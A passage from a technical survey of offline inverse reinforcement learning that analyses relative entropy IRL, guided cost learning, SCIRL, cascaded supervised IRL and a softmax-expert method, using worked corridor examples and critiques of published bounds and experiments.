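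D(τ) cancels because both policies act in the same environment. Z(θ) is still unknown, but it is the same for every trajectory, and averaging the remaining factor over the samples estimates it. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this self-normalised form in general. For the N recorded trajectories it gives

Σ P(τ | θ) fᵢ(τ) ≈ Σⱼ wⱼ fᵢ(τⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ, where wⱼ = [U(τⱼ) / π(τⱼ)] exp(θ · f(τⱼ))

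The complete algorithm is short:

1. Average the expert's feature counts over the expert set.
2. Compute the feature counts and the ratio U/π for every trajectory in the sampled set.
3. Start with some θ, such as all zeros, and compute the weights wⱼ.
4. Subtract the weighted average count and the tolerance term from the expert's count, and move θ in that direction.
5. Recompute the weights and repeat until θ settles.

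Each update is one pass over the recordings and uses no planning or new experience, so the reward estimation is strictly offline.

The learner still needs the ratio U/π, which is a trajectory's probability under the baseline divided by its probability under the sampler. Suppose the sampled set comes from an agent that goes right three times out of four, while the baseline still chooses at random. Of 16 trajectories, about 9 reach cell 3, and each of these gets a ratio of ¼ divided by 9/16, or 4/9. The six trajectories with one left move get 4/3 each, and the one with two left moves gets 4. The weighted share that reaches cell 3 is then 4 out of 16, the same as for the random agent, and the reward weight again settles at ln 27. Without the ratios, the share would be 9/16 and the weight would settle at ln 7, about 1.9.

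A programmed controller can log its action probabilities, but a recording of a person driving does not contain them. The learner can estimate them, or it can use the policy that generated the samples as its baseline, which makes every ratio 1 whatever that policy was. In the example, this choice gives a weight of ln 7, which is correct for a model that stays close to the agent that prefers going right.

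Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) object in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that the method cannot be applied when the baseline policy is unknown, which they say is generally the case. The derivation supports only a narrower objection. The user chooses the baseline, so the difficulty arises when the user wants a baseline other than the sampling policy and does not know the sampling policy's action probabilities.

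### What the choice of baseline changes

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that maximum entropy IRL and relative entropy IRL solve the same problem with different reference distributions. Maximum entropy IRL minimises the KL divergence from the dynamics alone, D(τ), while relative entropy IRL minimises the divergence from D(τ) U(τ). If all trajectories have the same length and the baseline policy is uniform, U(τ) is constant and the two models are the same.

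This suggests a version of maximum entropy IRL that avoids the need for a transition function by using the estimator above with U set to 1. Snoswell and colleagues warn that this version may be biased towards shorter trajectories, and they leave its evaluation to later work.

The algorithm they did test requires known dynamics. They found that the algorithms published by Ziebart and colleagues only approximate the necessary averages, and they used an exact calculation instead, which also handles demonstrations of different lengths. On FrozenLake, a test problem with 16 states and random transitions, they used 50 demonstrations and measured how much value the optimal policy for the learned reward loses under the true reward. The loss was 55 with the exact algorithm, compared with 634 and 597 for two earlier versions. The exact algorithm also scaled to taxi routes in Porto, with 292,604 road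 segments as states, where it predicted unseen routes better than the 2008 algorithm or a rule that always takes the shortest path. A road map supplies the transition function for the taxi routes, but a learner with only recordings could not run the algorithm.

### Racetrack, gridworld and ball-in-a-cup

Boularias and colleagues compared relative entropy IRL with three other methods. The first was maximum entropy IRL with a transition model estimated from uniformly random trajectories. The second was maximum margin planning with a trial-and-error learner in place of the planner. The third was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the most common expert action among the closest demonstrated states.

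The racetrack had 5,100 states, and the IRL methods had 10 expert demonstrations. Attempts to change speed succeeded 90% of the time at low speed and 20% of the time at high speed. The true reward was 5 for the finish line and −1 for leaving the track, and the learner had a feature for each, plus a constant. Relative entropy and maximum entropy IRL both learned rewards close to the true one, and the resulting policies were nearly optimal.

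This tie is weak evidence about whether doing without a transition model helps, because the experiment made the model easy to learn. Boularias and colleagues gave the maximum entropy learner the list of possible next states, so it only had to estimate the success probabilities. Every race also began on the same start line. The classifier learned to drive optimally too, but only after 100 expert demonstrations.

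The gridworld had 50 by 50 cells, random starting positions and moves that failed 30% of the time. The goal in one corner gave a reward of 1, and a random third of the other cells gave −1 each. The estimated transition model was inaccurate. Maximum entropy IRL failed to learn the reward at the goal, and its policies averaged a reward of zero. Relative entropy IRL learned a reward similar to the expert's from 10 demonstrations and only 10 random trajectories. As on the racetrack, Boularias and colleagues computed the final policies with the true dynamics.

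Ten random trajectories of 100 steps each can visit at most 1,000 of the 2,500 cells, and a random walk revisits many of them, so most trials probably never sampled the goal. If the goal had its own feature, that feature's weight would have kept rising in those trials, as in the corridor with zero tolerance. That would have done little harm in a task where reaching the goal matters most.

Ball-in-a-cup is a children's game in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. Its states and actions are continuous, and its dynamics are hard to model, so Boularias and colleagues left out the model-based method. They recorded 17 human movements with motion capture and used 10 successful ones as demonstrations. In the test, a local policy search started from the other seven, which were slightly perturbed so that the ball missed the cup. The reward used 29 features, such as the distance between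 ball and cup, each spread over 10 time windows. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the learned reward gave a 100% success rate, averaged over three runs. The maximum margin variant needed more samples.

One of the 29 features was "the ball is in the cup", which was also the measure of success. The designers had therefore already included the goal of the game as a feature, though the algorithm still had to find its weight among 290.

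### When the sampled set misses the goal

The estimate depends on the sampled set containing the behaviour that the reward should favour. In a longer corridor of 11 cells, with ten moves allowed, a trajectory reaches cell 11 only if every move is to the right, so a random trajectory does so with probability 1 in 1,024. A set of 100 random trajectories has about a 9% chance of including one that reaches the goal, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,070 trajectories.

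If none of the 100 sampled trajectories reaches the goal, the weighted count is zero for every θ. With a tolerance of 0.1, the subgradient then stays at 0.9, and the weight grows until the programmer stops the optimisation. If one trajectory reaches the goal, the weight settles at ln 891, about 6.8, but the correct value is ln 9,207, about 9.1.

This affects behaviour only when the reward has to balance several features, since with a single feature any positive weight leads the agent right. Suppose the corridor also contained a patch of rough ground that the expert sometimes avoids, even when that means arriving late. The sampled set would then have to show how much the goal matters relative to the patch, and a goal weight that grows without limit would eventually outweigh any penalty.

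Murphy notes that the importance-sampling estimate of Z is unbiased as long as the sampling policy gives every trajectory a positive probability. The random agent meets this condition in the long corridor, but the estimate is still poor. At the correct weight, the model's true count is 0.9. Estimates of this count from sets of 100 trajectories are 0 about 91% of the time and roughly 0.99 otherwise, so they average 0.09. The estimated count is one unbiased estimate divided by another, which does not make it unbiased, and the error disappears only as the sampled set grows.

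Even when the samples include the goal, a few of them can dominate the average. *X-MEN* (2022) gives the variance of an importance-sampled gradient as

(1/n) (E[w² h²] − μ²)

where w is the ratio of model probability to sampling probability, h is the gradient of a trajectory's return and μ is the true average. The weights enter squared, and they can grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory. For the agent that goes right three times out of four, with a uniform baseline, each right move contributes a factor of 2/3 to U/π and each left move a factor of 2. The mean square of this ratio is 4/3 for one move, 18 for ten moves and about 100,000 for forty. As a rough rule, dividing the number of samples by this figure gives the number of unweighted samples they are worth. On that rule, 100,000 trajectories of forty moves would be worth about one. Using the sampling policy as the baseline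 removes this source of variance but not the factor exp(θ · f(τ)).

### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, kept the exponential model and the importance-sampling estimate but let the sampling policy change. Their algorithm updates the reward from all the trajectories collected so far, improves the sampling policy slightly under the new reward, runs that policy to collect more trajectories, and repeats. The samples gradually concentrate on high-return trajectories, which contribute most to Z.

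Finn and colleagues also replaced the linear reward with a neural network. A linear reward requires designers to list in advance everything it may depend on, as with the 290 features for ball-in-a-cup. The estimator still works if θ · f(τ) becomes any function of the trajectory with a computable gradient. But a flexible reward makes the ambiguity of IRL worse, so they added two regularisation terms to restrict the reward. They trained a real robot on two manipulation tasks from human demonstrations, without hand-designed features, and found that adapting the sampling policy was crucial on complex robots.

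Guided cost learning is not offline in either sense, because the robot has to act throughout training. But one of its changes also helps with fixed data. Finn and colleagues added the demonstrations to the sampled set because, with small batches, the objective could otherwise become unbounded, and often did. Each trajectory's weight is then calculated from the average of its probabilities under all the policies that contributed samples, including the expert's.

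Suppose none of the 100 random trajectories in the 11-cell corridor reaches the goal, and we add 100 expert trajectories that all do. A trajectory that reaches the goal has probability 1 under the expert and 1/1,024 under the random agent, so its average probability is about ½. The average for every other trajectory is 1/2,048. Using these averages to reweight the trajectories gives θ = 9.13 for a tolerance of 0.1, which matches the correct value to two decimal places. This calculation requires the demonstrations' probabilities under the expert's policy. In practice the learner has to estimate them, as Finn and colleagues did by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the demonstrations.

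Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that guided cost learning is mathematically equivalent to a form of adversarial training. One model generates trajectories, and a second, with access to the generator's probabilities, learns to distinguish them from the expert's. The original importance-sampling estimate is still used, for instance in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

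### Luck counted as skill

When transitions are random, the model also has an error that more samples do not correct. It multiplies the probability of each trajectory by exp(θ · f(τ)), but a trajectory includes chance outcomes as well as the agent's choices. Raising the probability of successful trajectories therefore overstates the probability of favourable transitions.

In a slippery version of the three-cell corridor, a move to the right succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in place. The expert, who always tries to go right, reaches cell 3 in a quarter of the two-move trajectories. The random agent reaches it in one sixteenth. With zero tolerance, the model matches the expert's count at θ = ln 5, about 1.6. In the resulting distribution, the agent tries to go right on its first move only 60% of the time, and that attempt succeeds two times out of three. The model therefore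 reproduces the expert's results partly through good luck, although the expert had only average luck and always chose the better action.

Boularias and colleagues state that the return of the policy extracted from P differs from the expert's by at most Σ εᵢ|θᵢ|, which is zero here. The bound holds for the average return under P, but it can fail when the extracted policy runs in the real environment. In the slippery corridor, a policy that takes each action as often as P does reaches cell 3 only 11% of the time, while the expert reaches it 25% of the time. Optimising a new policy for the learned reward avoids this shortfall, since the best policy always goes right.

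When the reward involves a gamble, the error can reverse the predicted decision. In an example from Gleave and Toyer, an agent can take a safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that leads half the time to the goal and half the time to a state worth −100. The shortcut is far worse on average. But the model works as if the agent could choose the lucky outcome for a fixed penalty of ln 2 in log-probability, so with a small enough discount factor it predicts that the agent will take the shortcut.

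The FrozenLake experiment shows a related effect. Because transitions were random, even an optimal policy reached the goal in only about 82% of episodes, and the exact algorithm of Snoswell and colleagues never fully recovered the reward from such demonstrations. When they removed the unlucky episodes, the error fell to zero. But relative entropy IRL did well on the racetrack and the gridworld, which also had random transitions, so the flaw does not always spoil the learned reward.

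Gleave and Toyer point out that guided cost learning has the same problem, because its model is sound only for deterministic dynamics. Maximum causal entropy IRL, a later method by Ziebart and colleagues, corrects it by modelling only the agent's choices, each conditioned on what the agent knows at that moment. It evaluates an action by averaging over the possible next states, so its exact form needs the transition function, the requirement Boularias and colleagues had set out to remove.

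## Cascaded supervised IRL: classification, then regression

Relative entropy IRL weights whole trajectories, and the variance of its weights can grow exponentially with trajectory length. A classifier avoids this problem because it compares only the actions available in a single state. It treats each state in the expert set as an input and the expert's action there as the correct label. Klein and colleagues introduced two methods for getting a reward from such a classifier, structured classification-based IRL (SCIRL) in 2012 and cascaded supervised IRL (CSI) in 2013.

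### The large-margin classifier

Most classifiers compute a score q(s, a) for every action and predict the action with the highest score. Klein (2013), in *Contributions à l’apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, a doctoral thesis, describes a version with linear scores, q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), which goes back to Taskar and colleagues. For each recorded state sᵢ and expert action aᵢ it requires

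q(sᵢ, aᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ maxₐ [q(sᵢ, a) + L(sᵢ, a)]

The margin L is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other action, and ζᵢ is again the slack. Moving it into the objective gives the large-margin loss:

J(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ { maxₐ [q(sᵢ, a) + L(sᵢ, a)] − q(sᵢ, aᵢ) } + (λ/2)‖w‖²

This is the maximum margin planning objective with actions in place of policies. The same subgradient method minimises it, but the maximum is now over a handful of actions, so computing it doesn't require a planner.

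In the three-cell corridor, all-zero scores give a loss of 1 in every recorded state, because left's score plus its margin is 1 and right's score is 0. Scores of 1 for right and 0 for left reduce this loss to 0. So do scores of 6 and 5, because the loss, apart from the penalty on large weights, depends only on differences between scores in the same state.

### SCIRL: feature expectations as inputs

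An expert who is optimal for some reward also picks the highest-scoring action, where the score is the action value. If the reward is linear, R(s) = θ · φ(s), the value of taking action a and then following the expert's policy is

QE(s, a) = θ · μE(s, a), where μE(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | start in s, take a, then follow the expert ]

SCIRL makes the classifier's score take this form:

1. Estimate μE(s, a) for every recorded state and every action there.
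2. Train a linear classifier on the expert's actions, with these vectors as its input features.
3. Return the learned weights θ as the reward weights.

Each component of μE is the action-value function of the expert's policy for a reward equal to one feature. Step 1 therefore only evaluates this fixed policy, and no step searches for an optimal one.

With one feature per cell and γ = 0.9, the corridor gives these vectors:

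| Cell | μE after right | μE after left | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.9, 8.1) | (1.9, 0.81, 7.29) | (−0.9, 0.09, 0.81) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 9) | (0.9, 1.81, 7.29) | (−0.9, −0.81, 1.71) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 10) | (0, 0.9, 9.1) | (0, −0.9, 0.9) |

The smallest weights that give moving right a lead of 1 in every cell are about (−0.44, −0.33, 0.78). Cell 3 correctly gets the highest reward because the inputs encode where each action leads.

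That information has to come from somewhere. The column for left needs transitions that the expert never made, and a learner who takes them from a sampled set also has to know what the expert would do in the states they reach. For recordings of the expert alone, Klein and colleagues assume that a wrong action merely delays the expert by one step:

μ̂E(s, a) = γ μ̂E(s, aE) for every action a other than the expert's action aE

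Klein compares this to a passenger in a driving-school car briefly tugging at the wheel, after which the driver corrects the error and continues as before. The assumption fails where a single mistake is hard to undo.

The heuristic also changes what the classifier learns. Substituting it into the margin condition leaves

(1 − γ) θ · μ̂E(s, aE) ≥ 1

When the features describe only states, the condition depends on where the expert went, not on the alternatives. In the corridor, it requires a return of at least 10 from each recorded state. A constant reward of 1 achieves this, but the preference for small weights leads to about (0.15, 0.13, 1.20), a multiple of the expert's discounted visits from cell 1. The same happens in larger problems if every state has its own feature. Setting the subgradient of J to zero makes θ a weighted count of the expert's visits, with zero for states the expert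 never entered, so the learned reward favours states the expert visited.

### What the SCIRL bound covers

Klein and colleagues proved a bound for the version without the heuristic. If V⋆ and VE are the values of the optimal policy and the expert's policy under the learned reward R, then

0 ≤ E[V⋆(s) − VE(s)] ≤ C/(1 − γ) · [ε̄Q + εC · 2γ‖R‖/(1 − γ)]

The average is over the expert's stationary distribution, which weights each state by the long-run share of time the expert spends there. The classification error εC is the share of that time in which the classifier's action differs from the expert's, and ‖R‖ is the largest absolute reward. The term ε̄Q measures errors in the feature expectations by averaging, over states, the gap between the largest and smallest error in θ · μ̂E across actions, so an error shared by all actions adds nothing to it.

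The concentration coefficient C measures how much more often some other sequence of policies could visit a state than the expert does. Its minimum is 1, but it can be infinite. In the corridor, the expert eventually stays in cell 3, so cells 1 and 2 have zero stationary probability, and any policy that goes left makes C infinite. Even with C = 1 and γ = 0.9, each percentage point of classification error adds 1.8‖R‖ to the bound. No two policies can differ in value by more than 20‖R‖, so the bound becomes uninformative at an error of about 11%.

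A more basic limitation is that the bound applies only to the expert's suboptimality under the learned reward, which is exactly zero if the reward is zero everywhere. Klein and colleagues acknowledge this and answer that training is unlikely to return zero weights, because the classifier would then guess at random and have the worst possible classification error, (|A| − 1)/|A| for |A| actions. They also show that with exact feature expectations and a perfect classifier, the expert's policy is the only optimal one, which rules out the all-zero reward. Outside that ideal case, the bound sets no minimum on how much worse other policies must be.

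### CSI, step by step

SCIRL needs a linear reward, a restriction that Sanghvi and colleagues also point out, and it needs the feature expectations. Klein and colleagues removed both requirements in CSI by applying the inverse Bellman equation after classification:

1. Train any score-based classifier on the expert's states and actions. This gives a score function q.
2. Read q as an action-value function. For each transition (s, a, s′) in the sampled set, compute a reward value r̂ = q(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′).
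3. Train any regression method to predict r̂ from (s, a). The fitted function is the reward.

When transitions are random, the same pair (s, a) can lead to different next states and so to different values of r̂. The regression averages these values, and this average replaces the expectation in the inverse Bellman equation. The regression also extends the reward to pairs missing from the recordings. Unlike relative entropy IRL, CSI does not use the sampling policy's action probabilities.

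Step 2 is well justified because, with exact transition probabilities, any q the classifier finds satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for the reward computed from it. The classifier's policy is therefore optimal for that reward, and if the classifier predicts the expert's actions correctly, the expert's policy is optimal too.

How much the reward reveals about the task is another matter. Two score functions for the corridor, both with a lead of exactly 1 for right, give very different results:

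| Cell | Action | Next cell | Score A | Reward A | Score B | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 7.1 | −0.19 |
| 1 | right | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 2 | left | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 8 | 0.71 |
| 2 | right | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | left | 2 | 0 | −0.9 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 3 | right | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

Under reward A, the expert is optimal and earns 1 from every cell, while always going left earns −9. But the rewards are the same in all three cells, so they don't show that cell 3 is the goal.

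Suppose the controller is rewired so that "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. Reward A still gives 0.1 for "right", so an agent that maximises it moves to cell 1 and stays there. If the true reward is 1 in cell 3, this agent receives none of it. An agent given the true reward would learn to press "left" and receive 8.1 from the same start. This undermines a common argument for IRL, that a reward stays valid when the dynamics change.

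Reward B still leads to cell 3 when the actions are reversed, because its best policy is then to press "left" everywhere. The two score functions predict the same actions by the same margins and differ only by a constant added to both scores in each cell (7.1, 8 and 9). Adding c(s) to the scores in state s adds c(s) − γE[c(s′)] to the reward.

The expert's actions contain no evidence about these constants, so other parts of the classifier determine them. With a separate weight for each pair, the penalty on large weights would give scores of 0.5 and −0.5 and rewards of 0.05 and −0.95, the same uninformative pattern as A. Features shared between states may or may not do better. *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, by Piot, Geist and Pietquin, later introduced a method that handles this choice by adding a penalty that favours sparse rewards.

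### Expert transitions only, and the CSI bound

Without a sampled set, step 2 yields reward values only for the expert's own actions. A regression trained on those alone could give untried actions a higher reward than the expert's, since no data contradict it. Klein's heuristic adds an artificial example for every other action in each recorded state, with the value

r_min = minᵢ r̂ᵢ − 1

In the corridor with score A, the expert's actions all have the value 0.1, so left gets −0.9. This happens to be correct because every cell has the same best score. With score B, left would get −1 in every cell, while the correct values are −0.19, 0.71 and 0.90.

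The heuristic favours the expert's actions in recorded states, much like the reward of 0 for expert actions and −1 for all others. Its effect in other states depends on how the regression generalises.

For the version with a sampled set, the thesis gives a bound whose proof Klein credits to Bilal Piot:

0 ≤ E[V⋆(s) − VE(s)] ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · [εC Δq + εR (1 + C⋆)]

Here Δq is the largest gap between the best and worst score in any state. The regression error εR is the average absolute difference between the fitted reward and the exact inverse Bellman reward, under the policy that makes this average largest. It therefore includes errors on actions the expert never takes, and keeping it small requires good coverage of those actions. C⋆ is a concentration coefficient for a single policy, the optimal one for the learned reward, and is about 1 if that policy resembles the expert's. In the corridor,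 with Δq = 1, a classification error of 5%, a regression error of 0.02 and C⋆ = 1, the bound is 0.9. This is informative because the expert earns about 1 under this reward and the always-left policy earns −9.

Klein considers both errors easier to control than SCIRL's ε̄Q because they are ordinary supervised learning errors. But CSI's classifier uses no information about the dynamics, so its error may be larger on the same data. The all-zero reward also satisfies this criterion, whereas bounds for copying the expert by classification alone concern the expert's true reward.

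### Mountain car and highway

Klein tested the expert-only versions of both algorithms, and neither bound covers those versions. The scores used the true reward, which is more useful than measuring how close to optimal the expert is under the learned reward.

In the mountain car problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The expert started on the far left, moving away from the goal or standing still, and supplied 10, 30, 100 or 300 transitions. The two smallest sets usually did not contain a complete run. Relative entropy IRL also received 1,000 random trajectories of five steps each. For CSI, Klein used a support vector machine as the classifier and standard support vector regression with default settings. The score was the number of steps to the goal from a random starting state, capped at 300, over 100 repetitions.

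With 30 or more transitions, SCIRL outperformed both relative entropy IRL and the support vector machine used alone. Once the data contained a complete run, SCIRL came close to the expert. CSI performed about as well. But a batch reinforcement learning algorithm computed the final policies from the same 5,000 random transitions, so they did not come from expert data alone.

The comparison may also have put relative entropy IRL at a disadvantage. The method's derivation assumes that expert and sampled trajectories have the same length and the same distribution of starting states. Here, the random trajectories started anywhere and stopped after five steps, while the expert's started in one region and continued to the goal.

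The highway task is a driving simulator with 729 states and 5 actions. The expert's reward was 1 for driving at top speed, −0.5 for leaving the road and −1 for a collision. The learner received n trajectories of n steps, from 9 to 400 transitions in total, and relative entropy IRL received 100 further random walks of ten steps. Klein used the true dynamics to find the optimal policy for each learned reward, then averaged that policy's true value over all states. All three IRL methods did much better than the classifier alone, and their results were similar.

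Statistical tests separate CSI from SCIRL in some conditions:

| Task | Expert transitions | p-value for equal means |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Mountain car | 30 | 0.38 |
| Mountain car | 100 | 0.013 |
| Mountain car | 300 | 0.74 |
| Highway | 9 | 0.30 |
| Highway | 49 | 0.0089 |
| Highway | 100 | 0.0018 |
| Highway | 225 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Highway | 400 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |

CSI was ahead wherever the difference was significant at Klein's threshold of 0.01. The tiny p-value at 400 transitions shows that the advantage is real, but not that it is large. Klein needed an enlarged plot, with a value axis from 6.0 to 7.6, to tell the methods apart.

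An earlier highway experiment, in the 2012 paper, compared SCIRL with the projection version of apprenticeship learning, which used the exact transition model and solved a control problem in each of 70 iterations. SCIRL matched apprenticeship learning after about 100 expert transitions, and with 400 it ran roughly a hundred times faster. The classifier alone did worse with 400 transitions than SCIRL did with about ten.

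These results are good evidence that the rewards take little computation, but weaker evidence that they describe the task. Each highway state had its own feature, so neither the classifier nor the learned reward could generalise to unrecorded states. SCIRL with its heuristic amounted to a weighted count of the expert's visits. The good behaviour in unrecorded states must have come from the planner, which used the true dynamics and could steer the car back to states the expert had visited.

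Klein also began, but did not finish, work on Atari games and on a robot arm controlled through a brain–computer interface. The difficulty in both was optimising the learned reward, not computing it.

### The same idea for softmax experts

Van der Laan and colleagues rebuilt the combination of classification and regression in 2025 for experts who act at random in a particular way. A softmax expert chooses each action with probability

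π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′)

so costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Such behaviour is optimal for an agent that receives a bonus for randomness, or for one whose rewards include random shocks, with a Gumbel distribution, that an observer cannot see. The best next value in the Bellman equation becomes a "soft" maximum, and the inverse equation becomes

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[ log Σₐ′ exp Q(s′, a′) ]

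If we replace Q with the expert's log-probabilities, the second term is zero, because the probabilities in every state add up to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. This leaves r(s, a) = log π(a | s). A probabilistic classifier therefore already provides a reward that explains the expert's behaviour perfectly.

For some purposes this reward is enough. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under log π as under the true reward, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor do not change. If they do change, the reward needs more work, because every function of the form

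r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)]

explains the behaviour equally well. These are the same free constants as in the corridor table. To fix them, the method requires the rewards in each state to average to zero under a reference distribution ν(a | s) that the user chooses. Economists often do something similar by giving one action, such as buying nothing, a reward of zero. The requirement leads to a linear equation with exactly one bounded solution:

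c(s) = Σₐ ν(a | s) { −log π(a | s) + γE[c(s′)] }

This is the value function of the policy ν, with −log π(a | s) as the reward. The algorithm estimates it from recorded transitions:

1. Train a probabilistic classifier on the expert's actions and take û(s, a) = log π̂(a | s).
2. Start with v = 0, where v(s, a) will estimate E[c(s′)].
3. For each transition, compute the target y = Σₐ′ ν(a′ | s′) [γv(s′, a′) − û(s′, a′)]. Regress y on (s, a), and let the result replace v.
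4. Repeat step 3 for K rounds.
5. Compute c(s) = Σₐ ν(a | s) [γv(s, a) − û(s, a)] and return r̂(s, a) = û(s, a) + c(s) − γv(s, a).

Economists had used a related shortcut since 1993. Hotz and Miller's conditional choice probability method, which Sanghvi and colleagues analyse, computes soft values using an estimate of the expert's policy in place of the optimal policy, so the learner does not have to solve the control problem at every gradient step.

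### What the proof guarantees

The central theorem of van der Laan and colleagues limits the error in v after K rounds:

‖v − v*‖ ≤ εu/(1 − γ) + γᴷ‖vû − v₀‖ + Σₖ γᴷ⁻ᵏ ηₖ

Here v* is the exact solution and εu is the error in the log-probabilities. The second term is the starting error relative to vû, the solution for the estimated log-probabilities, and it shrinks with every round. The ηₖ are the errors of the individual regressions. A further result extends the bound to the reward itself. This is a stronger kind of guarantee than those for SCIRL and CSI, because the all-zero reward does not satisfy it unless the normalised reward is close to zero.

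The guarantee requires that the data cover the states and actions the reference policy would visit, and that the regression method be able to represent the target in every round. The log-probabilities must also be bounded, which rules out the corridor's deterministic expert, whose log π(left) is minus infinity.

The number of regressions can also be large. Van der Laan and colleagues state that it grows in proportion to log n, where n is the number of transitions, but the constant of proportionality depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.97, the value in their experiments, reducing the initial error to a hundredth of its size takes about 150 rounds of regression.

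The reward is also unique only under the normalisation, which the true reward may not satisfy. Suppose a softmax expert in the corridor has a true reward of 1 in cell 3 for either action. The true rewards there average 1 under any ν, so no choice of ν satisfies the requirement. With a uniform ν and perfect data, the method returns 0.25, 0.82 and 0.56 for right in cells 1, 2 and 3, and the negatives of these for left. These values are the advantages of each action over acting at random. These rewards explain the expert's behaviour perfectly, but after the swap they send the agent to cell 1, as reward A does.

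### What the gridworlds measure

Van der Laan and colleagues compared their method with maximum entropy IRL, using a linear reward, on three gridworlds. The first had 4 by 4 cells and the others 8 by 8, and only the third had a nonlinear true reward. Their table of results, averaged over 100 runs, includes these figures:

| Gridworld | Method | Error in Q-differences | Correlation | Agreement on best action |
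|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, linear | Maximum entropy | 0.17 | 0.996 | 1.00 |
| 4 × 4, linear | Classification and regression | 0.13 | 0.992 | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8, linear | Maximum entropy | 0.27 | 0.981 | 0.86 |
| 8 × 8, linear | Classification and regression | 0.017 | 0.999 | 0.93 |
| 8 × 8, nonlinear | Maximum entropy | 0.83 | 0.561 | 0.50 |
| 8 × 8, nonlinear | Classification and regression | 0.23 | 0.980 | 0.90 |

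The text of the paper gives different numbers for the same experiments. For the nonlinear gridworld, it reports correlations of 0.83 for maximum entropy IRL and 0.73 for the new method, which reverses their order. The new method's large advantage in that gridworld also comes from comparing a neural network with a linear model that cannot represent the true reward.

All methods used the true transition probabilities, so the experiments do not show how well the regressions work on recorded data. The methods were also scored on their errors in Q-differences, where a Q-difference is Q(s, a) minus the value of a fixed action in the same state. When Q is computed as r̂ + γv, substituting the formula in step 5 cancels v and leaves a difference between two of the classifier's log-probabilities. The reported errors therefore measure the classifier, and would be the same if the regression step had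 returned the wrong constants.

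## The inverse Bellman link between imitation and IRL

Cascaded supervised IRL treats a classifier's scores as action values and computes a reward from them. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2017, online 2016) generalise this step in *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that imitation, which learns a policy directly from the expert's actions, and IRL, which learns a reward, are equivalent problems when both are suitably defined. Geist (2016) makes the same argument in a French habilitation thesis, *Contrôle optimal et apprentissage automatique, applications aux interactions homme-machine*, and places the earlier algorithms within it.

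### Set-policies

A policy is optimal if every action it takes has the highest available value, however it divides its choices among equally good actions. Piot and colleagues therefore drop the probabilities and keep only the set of actions that a policy sometimes takes in each state. They call this a set-policy. In the three-cell corridor, the expert's set is {right} in every cell and the random agent's is {left, right}.

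The usual definition of IRL asks for a reward under which the expert is optimal. In terms of sets, the expert's actions in each state must all be among the optimal ones. The all-zero reward passes this test because it makes every action optimal. Geist gives two stricter definitions:

- **Exact IRL** looks for a reward whose optimal actions in each state are the expert's actions and no others.
- **Relaxed IRL** looks for a reward whose optimal actions are all among the expert's, though some of the expert's actions may be suboptimal.

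Suppose a driver passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Exact IRL requires a reward that makes both routes equally good, while relaxed IRL also accepts one that favours the left. Either way, an agent that optimises the learned reward takes only actions that the expert takes. If the expert is optimal, those actions are optimal for the expert's true reward too. In the corridor, the all-zero reward fails both definitions because it makes going left optimal.

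### A one-to-one map between scores and rewards

Let H be the set of score functions whose highest-scoring actions in every state are exactly the expert's. Let C be the set of rewards that solve exact IRL. The inverse Bellman equation turns each score function in H into a reward in C.

Different score functions give different rewards, because the Bellman optimality equation has only one solution for each reward. Every reward in C comes from some score function in H, namely the optimal action values for that reward. The map is therefore a one-to-one correspondence between H and C.

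Imitation and IRL are equivalent in the sense that finding a function in H is essentially a classification problem, and finding one in C is an IRL problem. The map pairs rewards with score functions, not with policies. It cannot be applied to a classifier that predicts an action without scoring the alternatives, and many score functions, each with its own reward, produce the same policy.

Going from scores to a reward takes one subtraction per state–action pair, plus an average over next states. Going from a reward to its scores takes far more computation, because it requires solving a control problem. CSI uses the first direction. Its classifier searches for a function in H, and its regression estimates the corresponding reward.

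SCIRL searches over rewards and needs the scores for each candidate, which take more computation to find than a reward does from given scores. To reduce this computation, it uses the action values of the expert's policy in place of the optimal ones. The replacement causes no error at a solution, because the two sets of values are the same if the expert is optimal for the learned reward.

### What the equivalence leaves open

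The map moves the ambiguity of IRL to the score function without reducing it. In the corridor, a score function is a table of six numbers, and it belongs to H as long as right scores higher than left in each of the three cells. C contains both the true reward, which is 1 in cell 3, and a reward that only restates the policy by giving 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others.

Excluding the all-zero reward still leaves rewards arbitrarily close to zero as exact solutions, because dividing every score by a large constant divides the reward by the same constant and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. A classifier with a margin prevents this, but the user must choose the margin because the equivalence does not provide one.

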